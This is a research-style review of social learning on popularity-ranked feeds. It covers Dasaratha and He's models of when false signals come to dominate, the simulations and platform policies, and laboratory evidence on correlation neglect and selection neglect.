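When λ = 1, a community cannot settle at 0.428 by chance. Dasaratha and He's theorem leaves this possibility open, because they did not need to rule it out for their argument, but one of Renlund's theorems excludes it. A process of this kind never converges to a point that repels it on both sides if some randomness remains there, and the feed is still random at 0.428.

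### Fewer fresh signals

Going from one endorsement per user to two creates a misleading steady state here because it reduces the share of popularity that comes from fresh signals. New posts account for half of all popularity points when each user endorses one post, and a third when each endorses two. New posts are true 55 percent of the time whatever the community believes, so they pull a misled feed back towards the truth, and each additional endorsement weakens that pull.

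The argument extends to any virality weight. Let a = λC/(1 + C), the share of feed slots that earlier endorsements fill. The remaining slots show signals at their natural accuracy of q. In a steady state, the probability y that a given slot holds a true signal must then satisfy

y = (1 − a)q + a·M(y).

This equation depends on λ and C only through a. In the example, it has a solution below one half only if a is at least 0.635. With one endorsement per user, a cannot exceed one half, but two endorsements can raise it to two thirds. With two, a reaches 0.635 at the critical virality weight, λ = 0.953.

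For feeds of seven signals and the same precision, a misleading steady state can exist only if a ≥ 0.570. The critical virality weight λ is then 0.76 with three endorsements per user, as Dasaratha and He found, and 0.85 with two. With one endorsement, there is no misleading steady state at any λ. To rank by popularity without this risk, a platform could limit how many endorsements each user gives or start each new post with more points.

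### What grouping changes by itself

We can isolate the effect of correlation between one user's endorsements by replacing each user with C separate readers. Each reader sees their own feed of K signals, drawn from the same pool, and endorses one signal from the majority side. One new signal arrives for every C readers. True signals still receive q + C·M(x) of the C + 1 new points on average, so the inflow accuracy function, the fixed points and the critical virality weight are unchanged. In this model, a misleading steady state is therefore possible even without that correlation.

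The comparison requires C, the number of endorsements per user, to be at most half of K, the number of signals in a feed, so that the majority side always has enough signals for all of a user's endorsements. A user with four endorsements and a feed split three to two would have to give one to the minority side, while four separate readers with one endorsement each would never have to do so.

Grouping makes each turn noisier because it multiplies the variance that comes from endorsements by C. For example, if x = 0.5, a feed's majority is equally likely to be true or false. With C = 2, one user's two endorsements are both right or both wrong, so the number of correct ones is 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. Two separate readers often disagree, so the variance is only 0.5. The new post adds 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 in both cases, which brings the variance of the number of correct points added to 1.2475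 with one user and 0.7475 with two readers.

This noise can also arise when different people do the endorsing. If two readers saw the same five signals, both would side with the same majority, and the variance would again be 1.2475. So a platform that shows many people the same few posts at the same moment can produce correlated endorsements even if nobody endorses more than one post.

The extra noise can change which steady state a community reaches, because the outcome depends on early luck. For example, a young community might have ten popularity points, five of them on true signals, and gain three more in the next turn. If all three go to false signals, viral accuracy falls to 5/13, or 0.385, which is below the threshold of 0.428. This happens with probability 0.225 if one user makes both endorsements and 0.1125 if two users make one each. The noise can also help a community. If only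 three of the ten points are on true signals, the next turn raises viral accuracy above the threshold with probability 0.09 if one user makes both endorsements and 0.015 if two users make one each. A community that crosses the threshold this early, in either direction, can still cross back.

Whether grouping does more harm than good is unproved because, as Dasaratha and He stress, there is no closed formula for the probabilities of reaching the different steady states. Harm seems more likely if a community starts with ten signals of precision 0.55. It then starts above the threshold 74 percent of the time, so there are more good starts that grouping could spoil than bad ones it could repair. A Pólya urn with 12 white and 8 black balls also suggests net harm, but the urn has no drift, while the feed drifts towards the truth above the threshold and away from it below. If grouping does change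 the probabilities of reaching each steady state, it could also change behavior above the critical virality weight, where a rational user's trust in the feed depends on how often communities end up misled.

Group endorsement matters less once a community has settled. In the informative steady state at 0.822, 96 percent of feeds have a true majority, so even separate readers seldom disagree. Lasmar and colleagues' formula for fluctuations around a fixed point uses only the average and variance of what each step adds, so it should also apply to the feed, even though the color of one ball is random. It implies that random deviations from 0.822 are about 12 percent larger with group endorsement than with separate readers. The extra noise matters most early on, while opinion is divided and each turn still moves the total noticeably.

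Detecting whether people endorsed signals in groups would take data on who endorsed what, not just like counts. Dasaratha and He derive the distribution of popularity across signals in a steady state, and their formula depends on users' behavior only through the steady state itself. The number of signals with r points falls roughly as a power of r, and it falls more slowly for whichever type of signal, true or false, dominates the feed. With two endorsements per user and λ = 1, the exponent in the informative steady state is 2.3 for true signals and 7.3 for false ones. If a separate reader made each endorsement, the distribution would be the same, because each signal would gain points at the same average rate.

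### Touchpoints

At the critical virality weight, the misleading steady state is a touchpoint, where the curve of φ touches the diagonal without crossing it. With five signals and two endorsements, the touchpoint is at a viral accuracy of 0.35, and viral accuracy drifts upwards on both sides of it. A community approaching from below can settle there only if noise does not carry it past the touchpoint. Group endorsement adds noise, so it might seem to push every community past the touchpoint and remove the misleading steady state at the critical weight.

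In Pemantle's analysis of urns that add one ball at a time, whether the share crosses a touchpoint depends on how quickly the gap between them shrinks compared with the remaining noise. After t steps, all future noise together typically moves the share by an amount proportional to 1/√t. If the drift, φ(x) − x, is a fixed fraction k of the gap, the gap shrinks like 1/t^k. When k is below one half, the gap shrinks more slowly than the noise, and there is a positive chance that the noise never carries the share across. Renlund proves a version of this result for a wider class of processes. The drift is always less than half the gap near a smooth touchpoint, because it is proportional to the square of the gap and so becomes a negligible fraction of the gap as the share approaches the point.

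The proof, which Renlund adapts from Pemantle, uses a series of checkpoints ever closer to the touchpoint, each with its own date, and the dates grow exponentially. If the process reaches one checkpoint after its date, it will very probably reach the next one late too. The probability of being early shrinks so fast from one checkpoint to the next that the process has a positive chance of being late at all of them. In that case it does not reach the touchpoint in finite time, so it never crosses, and the drift brings it ever closer from below.

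In the example, the gap after t users is roughly 1/(1.2 ln t), or six percentage points after a million users. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of users, to a trillion. The noise from all users after the first million typically adds up to about 0.03 percentage points, whether people endorse in pairs or singly. Grouping multiplies the noise by a constant but does not change how fast it fades, so the noise still shrinks faster than the gap. The sudden loss of accuracy at the critical virality weight should therefore also occur on a platform of separate readers.

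## Simulations: how often false signals come to dominate the feed

No formula gives the probability that a community reaches a misleading steady state, so Dasaratha and He estimated it by simulating their model for values of λ above the critical virality weight λ*. Between 23 and 36 percent of communities ended up misled.

### Finding out how rational users behave

All the simulations use a precision of 0.55 and three endorsements per user, with feeds of six, eight or ten signals. Each community starts with just enough random private signals to fill one feed, each with one popularity point. The virality weight rises from just above λ* to 1 in steps of 0.02.

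Users' best strategy depends on how often communities are misled, which in turn depends on the strategy they use. Dasaratha and He therefore guess a strategy, simulate communities that use it, and check whether it is the best reply to the feeds it produces. For each possible lead in the feed, a user can side with the majority, side with the minority or follow their own signal, which gives 27 candidate strategies for feeds of six signals, 81 for eight and 243 for ten.

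Each candidate first went through 10,000 simulated communities of 100,000 users. Those that passed, at the same λ or a neighboring one, went through 100,000 communities of 500,000 users. Borderline candidates went through a final round of one million communities of five million users each.

Where no candidate passed, Dasaratha and He looked for an equilibrium in which users randomize. Users follow the majority unless it leads by exactly two signals, in which case they follow their own signal with some probability p. They found exactly one such equilibrium for every combination of feed size and λ, but they searched only this family of randomized strategies, so there may be others.

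### The drop at the critical virality weight

| Signals in feed (K) | Critical virality weight λ* | Expected viral accuracy just below λ* | First λ simulated above λ* | Expected viral accuracy there | Probability of the misleading steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.878 | 0.857 | 0.88 | 0.673 | 0.317 |
| 8 | 0.783 | 0.862 | 0.80 | 0.673 | 0.306 |
| 10 | 0.718 | 0.866 | 0.72 | 0.703 | 0.274 |

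The drop comes entirely from the misled communities. With six signals per feed, communities in the informative steady state have a viral accuracy of 0.857 on both sides of λ*, while the misled ones settle at 0.277. Averaged over all communities, the share of endorsements going to true signals falls from 96 to 71 percent.

These are long-run figures, and the drop would probably be less abrupt on a real platform. With six signals per feed and λ = 0.86, there is no misleading steady state, but a community whose viral accuracy has fallen to 0.30 recovers extremely slowly. By a rough calculation from the average drift, it would have to grow tens of millions of times larger before true signals held half of the popularity points. Some communities would therefore also look misled at values of λ slightly below the threshold.

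### Three ways of treating a narrow majority

How users react to a narrow majority, meaning a lead of two signals, depends on λ:

| Signals in feed | Users always follow it | Users sometimes follow their own signal instead | Users always follow their own signal instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | λ from 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.98 to 1 | – |
| 8 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.86 to 1 | – |
| 10 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.94 to 1 |

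Just below λ*, a user who sees four signals for A and two for B believes in A with probability 0.95. At λ = 0.88, that probability falls to 0.61. This is still higher than the 0.55 a private signal provides, so following the majority remains the best choice.

As λ rises further, a narrow majority becomes weaker evidence. Between λ = 0.88 and λ = 0.96, the share of misled communities rises from 32 to 36 percent, and viral accuracy in those communities falls from 0.28 to 0.18. Narrow majorities are also more common in misled communities, because new posts are mostly true and keep misled feeds from becoming quite as one-sided as informative ones. At λ = 0.96, the steady states imply that 26 percent of feeds in misled communities split four to two, compared with 17 percent in informative ones. Seeing such a split should raise a user's estimate of the probability that their community is misled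 from 36 to 46 percent. The narrow majority then provides almost exactly as much evidence as one private signal.

Beyond that point, users are indifferent when a narrow majority contradicts their own signal, and in that case they follow their signal with probability p. With eight signals per feed, p rises from 0.10 at λ = 0.86 to 0.73 at λ = 1. With ten signals, p reaches 0.96 at λ = 0.92. At λ = 0.94 and above, users with ten signals follow what Dasaratha and He call the supermajority rule: they side with the majority only if it leads by at least four.

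(Indifference requires a belief of exactly 0.55 after a narrow majority. The paper's estimates for the randomized equilibria lie between 0.543 and 0.549, which gives an idea of the numerical error.)

### Why a more viral feed can become more accurate

In the simulations, raising λ makes the misleading steady state less likely in the range where users randomize. With eight signals per feed, raising λ from 0.84 to 1 lowers the probability of that state from 0.33 to 0.27 and raises expected viral accuracy from 0.649 to 0.703. If users kept to one strategy, a higher λ would mislead more communities.

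This happens because users are indifferent between following a narrow majority and following their own signal. If λ rose and nobody changed their behavior, narrow majorities would become less reliable than private signals. Users therefore start to follow their own signals more often. Each user who does so adds independent evidence to the popularity scores, which makes the feed more reliable for others. The shift stops only when a narrow majority is again as reliable as one private signal. In these simulations, the shift more than offsets the direct harm from the higher λ. Indifferent people in Awaya and Krishna's queue help those behind them in the same way.

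With ten signals per feed, users stop adjusting once λ reaches 0.94, because they already ignore every narrow majority and a lead of four is still better evidence than a private signal. Expected viral accuracy then falls from 0.724 at λ = 0.94 to 0.679 at λ = 1.

A model that assumed a fixed majority rule would not show the improvement. The improvement offsets only part of the loss. The highest expected viral accuracy in any simulation above the threshold is 0.727, compared with 0.866 for feeds of the same size just below the threshold.

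### What people believe in a misled community

Across the simulations, users in misled communities have an average belief in the truth of between 0.29 and 0.37 after seeing their feed, so they are wrong but far from certain. With ten signals per feed and λ = 1, even a unanimous feed justifies a belief of only 0.82, whereas just below λ* the same feed would make a user practically certain.

This caution helps few of them reach the right conclusion. In the misleading steady state with ten signals and λ = 1, 98 percent of feeds contain more false signals than true ones. With six signals and λ = 0.88, the figure is 73 percent. A larger feed is a more representative sample of what is popular, so when popular signals are mostly false, fewer users see a feed that would lead them to the right conclusion.

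### Random signals first, popular signals later

Whether false signals come to dominate a simulated community's feed depends heavily on the first few signals. For all three feed sizes, the starting pool has a 26 percent chance of containing more false signals than true ones. Dasaratha and He's Proposition 5 shows how a platform can reduce the influence of a bad start without knowing which signals are true. The platform fills feeds at random (λ = 0) for a fixed number of early users and then ranks purely by popularity (λ = 1).

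While feeds are random, independent posts accumulate before popularity can amplify any of them. In the earlier example with seven signals per feed, viral accuracy approaches 0.594 during this phase, and it needs to be above 0.480 when the platform switches to popularity. By making the random phase long enough, the platform can make it as unlikely as it wants that viral accuracy is below 0.480 at the switch. By a rough calculation, that probability is about one in five after 100 users and one in five hundred after 1,000.

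Dasaratha and He also prove that no fixed λ, with any strategy, has a steady state above the level this policy reaches. In the example, the gain over a constant λ just below the threshold is modest, from 0.853 to 0.884. The policy's main advantage may be that the platform doesn't have to keep λ just below a threshold that depends on the precision of users' signals, which the platform may not know.

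The result assumes that the platform sets the length of the random phase in advance and that the community is very large compared with the number of users in that phase. Users don't know when they arrived, so the proof relies on nearly everyone arriving after the feed has become accurate. Dasaratha and He give no figure for how large the community must be. They show that the majority rule is an equilibrium under these assumptions, but not that it is the only one.

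The state also has to stay the same, so a real platform would need to recognize each new question and start again with random feeds. Early users are at a disadvantage because random feeds are less reliable, but they are still better off than the first people under Banerjee's similar proposal, who would see nobody else's choices.

### When the early evidence comes from shared sources

Dasaratha and He's simulations vary only the feed size and λ. Every user endorses three signals, so the simulations don't test whether endorsing signals in groups misleads more communities than endorsing them one at a time. Precision is always 0.55, and private signals are independent throughout.

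Proposition 5 requires independent signals, because a random phase helps only if new posts bring new evidence. Suppose the early users formed five equal groups, each repeating a different source with a precision of 0.55. The probability that most of their posts were false would then be 0.41, however long the random phase lasted.

Shared evidence can also affect who posts first. In *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* (2023), Stickler, Ott and colleagues simulated groups of rational observers, some with 100 or more members, who could not see each other. At each step, all the observers made the same observation with probability c; otherwise, each made a separate one. Each decided once their evidence reached a fixed threshold. The group's average accuracy was the same at every c, but early deciders were less accurate than late ones, by as much as 20 percent. The first decider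 was least accurate when about half of the observations were shared.

Misleading shared evidence pushes everyone towards the same mistake. Observers whose separate evidence agrees with the misleading shared evidence decide quickly, while those whose separate evidence contradicts it are still undecided. In a small case that can be solved exactly, two people each wait until the observations favoring one answer outnumber those favoring the other by two, and each observation is right 73 percent of the time. Someone deciding alone is right 88.1 percent of the time. If half of the observations are shared, the first person to decide is right 86.2 percent of the time and the second is right 90.0 percent of the time.

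The effect is larger in bigger groups, and taking a majority vote of the first fifth of deciders helps only a little. If users post as soon as they are convinced, a feed's earliest posts may therefore be its least reliable. Users in Dasaratha and He's simulations arrive in random order, so the simulations do not include this risk.

### Dividing a crowd that shares a source

When many people follow the same source, splitting them into subgroups can limit that source's influence. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, simulated groups in which each subgroup takes a majority vote and the subgroups then vote with equal weight. But when everyone has independent information, this arrangement always lowers accuracy, because minority votes within each subgroup don't count in the final vote.

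Dividing a group into subgroups that each cast one vote can raise accuracy when members share a source. In one of Kao and Couzin's cases, each of 51 people has a 60 percent chance of following an independent cue, which is right 65 percent of the time, and otherwise follows a shared cue that is no better than a coin toss. A simple majority of all 51 works out to be right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a group of five. The best division they found puts 45 people in one subgroup and leaves the other six on their own. It is right about 58 percent of the time, as accurate as an undivided group of about 18. The shared cue usually decides the vote of the 45, which counts as only one of seven votes.

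Clustered networks can have a similar effect by preventing agreement. *The wisdom of stalemates* (Winklmayr, Kao and colleagues, 2020) simulates groups of 3 to 200 people, with about five neighbors each, who repeatedly adopt the majority opinion among their neighbors. Suppose 30 percent of them follow a shared cue and the rest have independent signals of precision 0.6. Then 72 percent start with the correct opinion if the cue is right, and 58 percent start with the wrong one if it is wrong. Because the wrong majority is smaller, the group is more likely to get stuck before reaching a consensus when the cue is wrong.

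Winklmayr and colleagues find that groups that reach a consensus become more accurate as they grow, even where a simple majority vote would be only as accurate as the shared cue. More clustering strengthens this effect. But their accuracy figures exclude groups that didn't reach a consensus, so the benefit depends on a stalemate doing little harm.

### Communication and network structure

Other simulations measure the effect of communication by comparing each agent with a copy that receives the same outside evidence but doesn't communicate. Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018), in *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, placed between 4 and 100 agents in networks and ran 100 simulations of 50 steps for each setting. The agents treated what others told them as independent evidence. When outside evidence had a precision of 0.55, communication made individuals more accurate but lowered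 the accuracy of the majority vote by almost 20 percentage points, even in the largest groups. Majority voting improved accuracy more when agents received outside evidence more often and communicated less.

A later study, *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024), simulated networks of 30, 60 or 90 agents. Communication also made these societies more likely to contain both agents who were almost certain that a claim was true and others who were almost certain that it was false. This happened more often in larger networks. Such a lasting split is unlikely in Dasaratha and He's model, because all users draw on the same pool of signals with the same ranking.

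Simulations give different results on whether clustering helps people find the truth. In *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020) attribute 96 percent of the variation in accuracy across networks to the number of connections and clustering. They found that more of either makes a group more likely to lock into a false opinion. *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2025) reports that networks of 100 people agree on the truth more often when they are less clustered. That finding is compatible with Winklmayr and colleagues' result, because a stalemate counts as a failure to agree on the truth but not as a wrong decision.

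*The Impact of Network Connectivity on Collective Learning* (Crosscombe and Lawry, 2021) is harder to reconcile with these findings. Its simulations also show that connecting everyone to everyone raises the average error, but in them regular networks, which are usually highly clustered, do better than more random ones. Even the advantage of having fewer connections is not general. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) reexamined earlier models that favored sparse networks and found that the advantage did not hold under different parameter values.

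## Laboratory experiments: do people discount repeated information?

In the rational models, users know how other people's evidence overlaps and correct for it. In experiments, most people treat dependent reports as independent, an error called correlation neglect, unless the overlap is easy to trace or someone points it out.

### Counting one signal four times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people double-count information that reaches them by several routes. Participants estimated ten quantities, such as the number of items in an imaginary container, and earned more for accurate estimates. For each quantity, four computers, A to D, drew independent signals. Participants saw A's signal directly and heard about the others from three intermediaries. In the uncorrelated treatment, the intermediaries passed on the signals of B, C and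 D. In the correlated treatment, each intermediary reported the average of A's signal and one of the others, and participants knew this.

In one task the four signals, A to D, were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. Participants in the correlated treatment saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. To get to 7.75, they had to recover B's signal by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and do the same for C and D. Someone who just averages the four visible numbers gives A's signal a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4, and the estimate is only as accurate as an average of 2.3 independent signals.

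Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the rational estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers:

| Version of the task | Participants | Median neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 47 | 0.05 |
| Correlated | 47 | 0.68 |
| Correlated, with triple the stakes | 47 | 0.65 |
| Correlated, with a known prior and a fourth intermediary | 48 | 0.39 |
| Correlated, with fewer signals and reports | 47 | 0.00 |
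| Correlated, with a hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 46 | 0.09 |
| Correlated, with advice to work out the computers' average | 47 | 0.00 |
| Correlated and uncorrelated tasks in alternation | 47 | 0.02 |

Participants in the basic correlated treatment earned €10.25 on average, compared with €12.92 in the uncorrelated one. Their estimates didn't improve over the ten tasks.

Participants differed widely, which the medians don't show. Enke and Zimmermann sorted the 94 participants from the normal-stakes and high-stakes correlated treatments into two statistical types. About 17 percent made almost no systematic error, and the other 83 percent had an average neglect of 0.79. Allowing for a third type separated out a small group whose answers were mostly erratic.

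### Noticing the overlap

When the instructions told people to work out the average of the computers' signals, the typical participant did so correctly, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The hint about the intermediaries removed most of the error, even though it added no new information and did not explain how to do the task. Simplifying the task also brought the median to zero, although individual answers still varied widely.

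People did correct for distortions in individual numbers. In another treatment, the intermediaries multiplied the signals of B, C and D by 1.5, and almost everyone adjusted for it. A further treatment combined distortion with a shared component by having machines add a known constant to the intermediaries' averages. In the example above the constant was −6, so participants saw 12, 4.5, 5 and 0. Most people added the 6 back but did not correct for the component the numbers shared. Their median estimate was 9, close to the 9.2 of people who had seen the averages without the constant.

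The error persisted when people traded in a market. Enke and Zimmermann had groups of four buyers and four sellers trade assets whose values were the quantities from the estimation task. Traders learned the true value after every round and could watch each other's offers, but median neglect among the 144 traders with correlated information was still 0.69.

### Adding in a queue, subtracting in a crowd

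Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, designed a task that required no knowledge of probability. Each of 168 students in London received a number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 coin flips. Students had to add their own number to the numbers received by everyone who had gone before them, and enter the sum. They could see all earlier entries but not the numbers earlier students had received. An exact answer earned £24, and students lost 25 pence for each unit of error.

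Half of the students moved one at a time. The latest entry should then already contain the whole sum, so each student only had to add their own number to it. About 75 percent of entries followed this rule. The rest mostly overcounted, and their errors carried over into later entries, so from the fourth period on only 17 percent of entries hit the target exactly. Students still earned £18.25 on average, more than the £16.99 they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

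The other half moved four at a time. Suppose the first four people enter −8, −10, −6 and 6, a total of −18. The next four have the numbers 2, 4, −6 and 10. They each add −18 and enter −16, −14, −24 and −8, a total of −62. The true sum of all eight numbers is −8, but each of the second four entries includes the first four numbers. A person in the third period has to take −62, subtract −18 three times, and add their own number. Someone who adds up all eight entries starts from −80 instead of −8.

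About 35 percent of students subtracted earlier entries in the third period, and about 10 percent did in later periods, when the correct formula is more complicated. Most games ended with entries ten times too far from zero, and students would have earned substantially more by ignoring each other. Eyster and colleagues calculate that the best uniform correction would have been to shrink what students inferred from others by 98 percent, compared with 31 percent in the queue.

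The good results in the queue are therefore weak evidence that people understand redundancy, because the correct rule there looks just like ordinary imitation. The results also depend on the queue being short. Eyster and colleagues simulated a queue of 48 turns in which 81 percent of players follow the correct rule, 11 percent add up every entry they see and 8 percent use only their own number. The last player earns £8.26 on average, but could earn £11.87 by relying on their own numbers alone.

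Users who read each other's posts are usually closer to the setting where several people act at once than to the one where people act one at a time. Dasaratha and colleagues showed that people can, in theory, remove a hidden source's error from media reports, but this also requires subtracting some reports from others. Few people seem likely to do this unprompted.

### More neighbors, less learning

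If people overcount early opinions, seeing more of their predecessors' guesses could make them less accurate. Dasaratha and He (2019) tested this in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* with 1,040 online workers in groups of 40. Each person guessed which of two equally likely states was true, using a private signal and the guesses of some predecessors. The chance of seeing each predecessor's guess was 25 percent in sparse networks and 75 percent in dense ones, with 130 groups of each kind.

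Among the last eight people in each group, the percentage of correct guesses was:

| | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| Using the private signal alone | 69 | 69 |
| Actual participants | 78 | 73 |
| Predicted if everyone neglects correlation | 88 | 78 |
| Predicted if everyone is rational | – | at least 97 |

Social learning raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks and 4.1 in dense ones (p = 0.024). People in the last eight positions went against their own signals about equally often in both types of network, but when they did, they were right 82 percent of the time in sparse networks and 71 percent in dense ones. People in earlier positions did slightly better in dense networks, as the neglect model also predicts, because those with few predecessors benefit from seeing more of them.

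Noguchi and colleagues showed that a sparse network can outperform a dense one even if everyone is rational, so better performance in sparse networks doesn't by itself show that people fail to discount repeated information. But rational participants in the dense networks would have been right at least 97 percent of the time, so sparse networks could have beaten them by at most 3 percentage points.

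A second experiment, with 624 people, gives more direct evidence. The first 32 people in each group saw no one else's guess, so their guesses were independent given the state. Later participants saw either about a quarter or about three quarters of these guesses. Here, seeing more guesses raised accuracy from 68.2 percent to 72.5 percent (p = 0.039).

These figures also show that people made too little use of independent opinions. By a rough calculation, the first 32 people were each right a little over 60 percent of the time, so the majority opinion among 24 of them would have been right almost 90 percent of the time. In the main experiment, people also went against their own signals only 37 percent as often as the neglect model predicts. People can give a crowd too little weight overall while still giving its earliest members too much weight relative to the rest.

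### Groups that keep each other wrong

Participants in these experiments cannot revise their guesses, but Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) allowed revision in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*. They placed 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico City in networks of seven. Each participant received one private signal about which of two possible states was true, guessed the state, saw their neighbors' guesses and guessed again over several rounds.

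A rational person would try to work out what each neighbor had learned and from whom. A simpler rule is to adopt whatever most neighbors guessed last time, but a tight group that follows it can get stuck. Suppose four friends are all connected to each other and each has one outside contact. If all four guess B, each sees three friends who agree and at most one outsider who doesn't, so none of them will change their guess. Chandrasekhar and colleagues use the term "clan" for such a group, whose members have more links inside it than outside.

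When a clan had agreed on a wrong guess that rational members would have abandoned, Indian villagers stuck to it 95 percent of the time and Mexican students 30 percent. The experiment also tested for double counting, using cases where a participant could see everyone a particular neighbor could see, so changes in that neighbor's guesses gave them no new information. Villagers reacted to such changes 93 percent of the time and students 61 percent.

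In the best-fitting model, 10 percent of the villagers and 50 percent of the students are rational learners, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The samples differ in education and in many other ways, so the gap may have several causes. Still, it suggests that no single rate of correlation neglect applies to every online community.

### When people do allow for shared sources

People did better in other experiments. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, asked people to judge which of two urns a set of colored balls came from, after hearing from informants who had drawn some of the balls. According to Cognition and Culture's *Sensitivity to shared information in social learning*, a discussion of the three experiments, people responded to how much information the informants actually provided. Participants knew the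 color mix of each urn and had little to keep track of except who had seen which ball.

*Treasure Hunt*, by Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, is a field experiment on real conversations. It compares a model in which people double-count signals that reach them by several paths with one in which they avoid this by "tagging" information with its source. The tagging model fits better, but only once the analysis accounts for how poorly information travels. Signals moved at most two steps through the network, and second-hand signals arrived garbled. Over such short distances, it's probably easy to remember whose information it was.

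In experiments with news reports, the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that people were equally confident in a conclusion whether several reports drew on independent primary sources or all drew on the same one. This held even right after participants had said that independent sources were more believable. The researchers called this the illusion of consensus.

Equal confidence can have two explanations, though. People may count repeated reports as separate evidence, which is correlation neglect. Or they may suspect that sources the experimenters meant to be independent actually overlap, for example because two pollsters use the same methods. The follow-up described in Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* supports the second explanation at least in part. When the researchers made clear that the sources had used different data and methods, the illusion shrank, and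 people found a true consensus more convincing than a false one. The materials included fictional Twitter posts in which news outlets cited either the same pollster or different ones.

Whether people neglect correlation also depends on how they learn about it. *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, by Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, found that people choosing investments ignored the correlation between assets when they read a description of it, but allowed for it after sampling the assets' joint returns. In *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), people who knew how two lotteries were related watched results from both, then valued one of them. They showed no sign of the neglect that reasoning from similar past cases would produce, although their valuations were not fully Bayesian when the correlation was negative. Both experiments concern gambles rather than repeated reports,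 so they are only indirect evidence about social media.

Comparisons within a single experiment are the most reliable evidence of why people neglect repetition more in some settings than in others. Enke and Zimmermann reduced neglect by simplifying the information or directing attention to the overlap, and Eyster and colleagues increased it by requiring participants to subtract. The other studies fit this pattern, but they differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Online, readers can tag information by its source if a post names it, but a "like" gives them almost nothing to tag.

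### What neglect does to a crowd

Mudekereza (2025), in *Correlation Neglect in Games*, studies people who judge what a whole population is doing from a sample of their contacts. They treat the sample as independent, though it is correlated. A large independent sample is very precise, so people with large samples become confident. Their confidence is misplaced because the average of a correlated sample keeps varying however large the sample is.

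Suppose people are deciding whether to visit a beach. Their benefits from visiting an empty beach are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and crowding reduces each visitor's benefit by the square of the share of people who go. If everyone knew that share, 62 percent would go. Now suppose each person instead observes a very large sample in which any two observations have a correlation of 0.5. Only 56 percent go, because overestimates of the crowd raise the average perceived loss from crowding by more than underestimates lower it. With a correlation of one, each person sees either a full beach or an empty one, so half the population is certain that everyone is going and the other half is certain that nobody is. More observations would not bring their beliefs closer together.

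Mudekereza argues that this false precision leads to polarization and information cascades. People who know the correlation avoid false precision by giving their samples less weight. But his model is about predicting other people's behavior, so it doesn't directly show how often a community settles on a false claim.

The effect of ignoring repetition can be calculated for Awaya and Krishna's queue. In their example, when each person has a 90 percent chance of sharing the predecessor's source, ignoring the repetition raises the probability of a wrong herd from 0.256 to 0.296. If people notice half of the repetition, and so put the chance at 45 percent, the probability is 0.291. They herd on B after the first three people choose B, whereas people who knew the true chance would herd only after eleven had. Partial neglect, which most participants in the experiments show, would therefore remove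 nearly all of the resilience that Awaya and Krishna found.

### Evidence that never arrives

Unlike correlation neglect, which is a mistake about evidence people see, selection neglect is a mistake about evidence they don't see, and it can occur even if every signal is independent. Suppose ten independent signals of precision 0.7 arrive, four for A and six for B, and a friend passes on only those for A. A reader who knows that there were ten signals and that the friend shares only those for A should infer that the other six favor B, and put the odds at 5.4 to 1 in favor of B. A reader who considers only the four visible signals puts the odds at about 30 to 1 in favor of A.

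Another reader, whose friend passes on only signals for B, would put the odds at about 161 to 1 in favor of B. Doubling the news in the same proportions would square both sets of odds, so more information would drive the two readers further apart.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) tested whether people ignore signals they are not shown. Some participants corrected fully for the missing signals, while many stated exactly the belief that would follow from ignoring them. As with correlation neglect, the average hides large differences between people. Naming the source of each post would help with double counting, but it would not help a reader whose friend passes on only the signals that favor one side. That reader needs to know how many signals the friend held back.

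A feed that ranks by popularity creates both problems. In a misled community, users see signals that are prominent because of the same earlier endorsements, and most of the signals they don't see are true.

### Sharing a misreading

People can also reach the same wrong conclusion because they share a mistaken idea of what the evidence means. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models people who keep receiving independent signals and exchange both their beliefs and their interpretations of what each hypothesis predicts. These interpretations converge to a shared one, with those of influential people given the most weight. Everyone then becomes certain of whichever hypothesis best fits the data under that shared interpretation.

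One of their examples is a population judging a vaccine by who ends up in hospital. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the population is vaccinated and the vaccine cuts the risk of severe illness by two thirds. A quarter of severe cases will then be vaccinated people. An influential commentator says that vaccinated people would make up only 5 percent of severe cases if the vaccine worked and 50 percent if it were useless. People who accept this will count each vaccinated patient as evidence of 10 to 1 against the vaccine and each unvaccinated patient as evidence of 1.9 to 1 for it. After 100 severe cases, 25 of them vaccinated, they will have counted evidence of more than 10,000 to 1 that the vaccine is useless, even though it works.

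The population in this example can reach the wrong conclusion even though nobody has counted anything twice or overlooked missing cases. Under the model's pooling rule, this happens if people with the misreading hold more than about 73 percent of the influence over interpretations. Below that level, people who read the data correctly bring the rest to the right conclusion. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides assume that people revise their expectations only through conversation, never by checking them against data. This isolates the effect of conversation but probably overstates how long a misreading would last.

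### Which predictions survive

People in these experiments learn from each other, and more independent opinions make them more accurate, as the rational models predict. The models' predictions are least accurate when they rely on people subtracting shared influences or waiting longer when signals repeat. No participant faced signals that repeat along a queue, so these experiments don't test the calculated figure of 0.291 for partial neglect.

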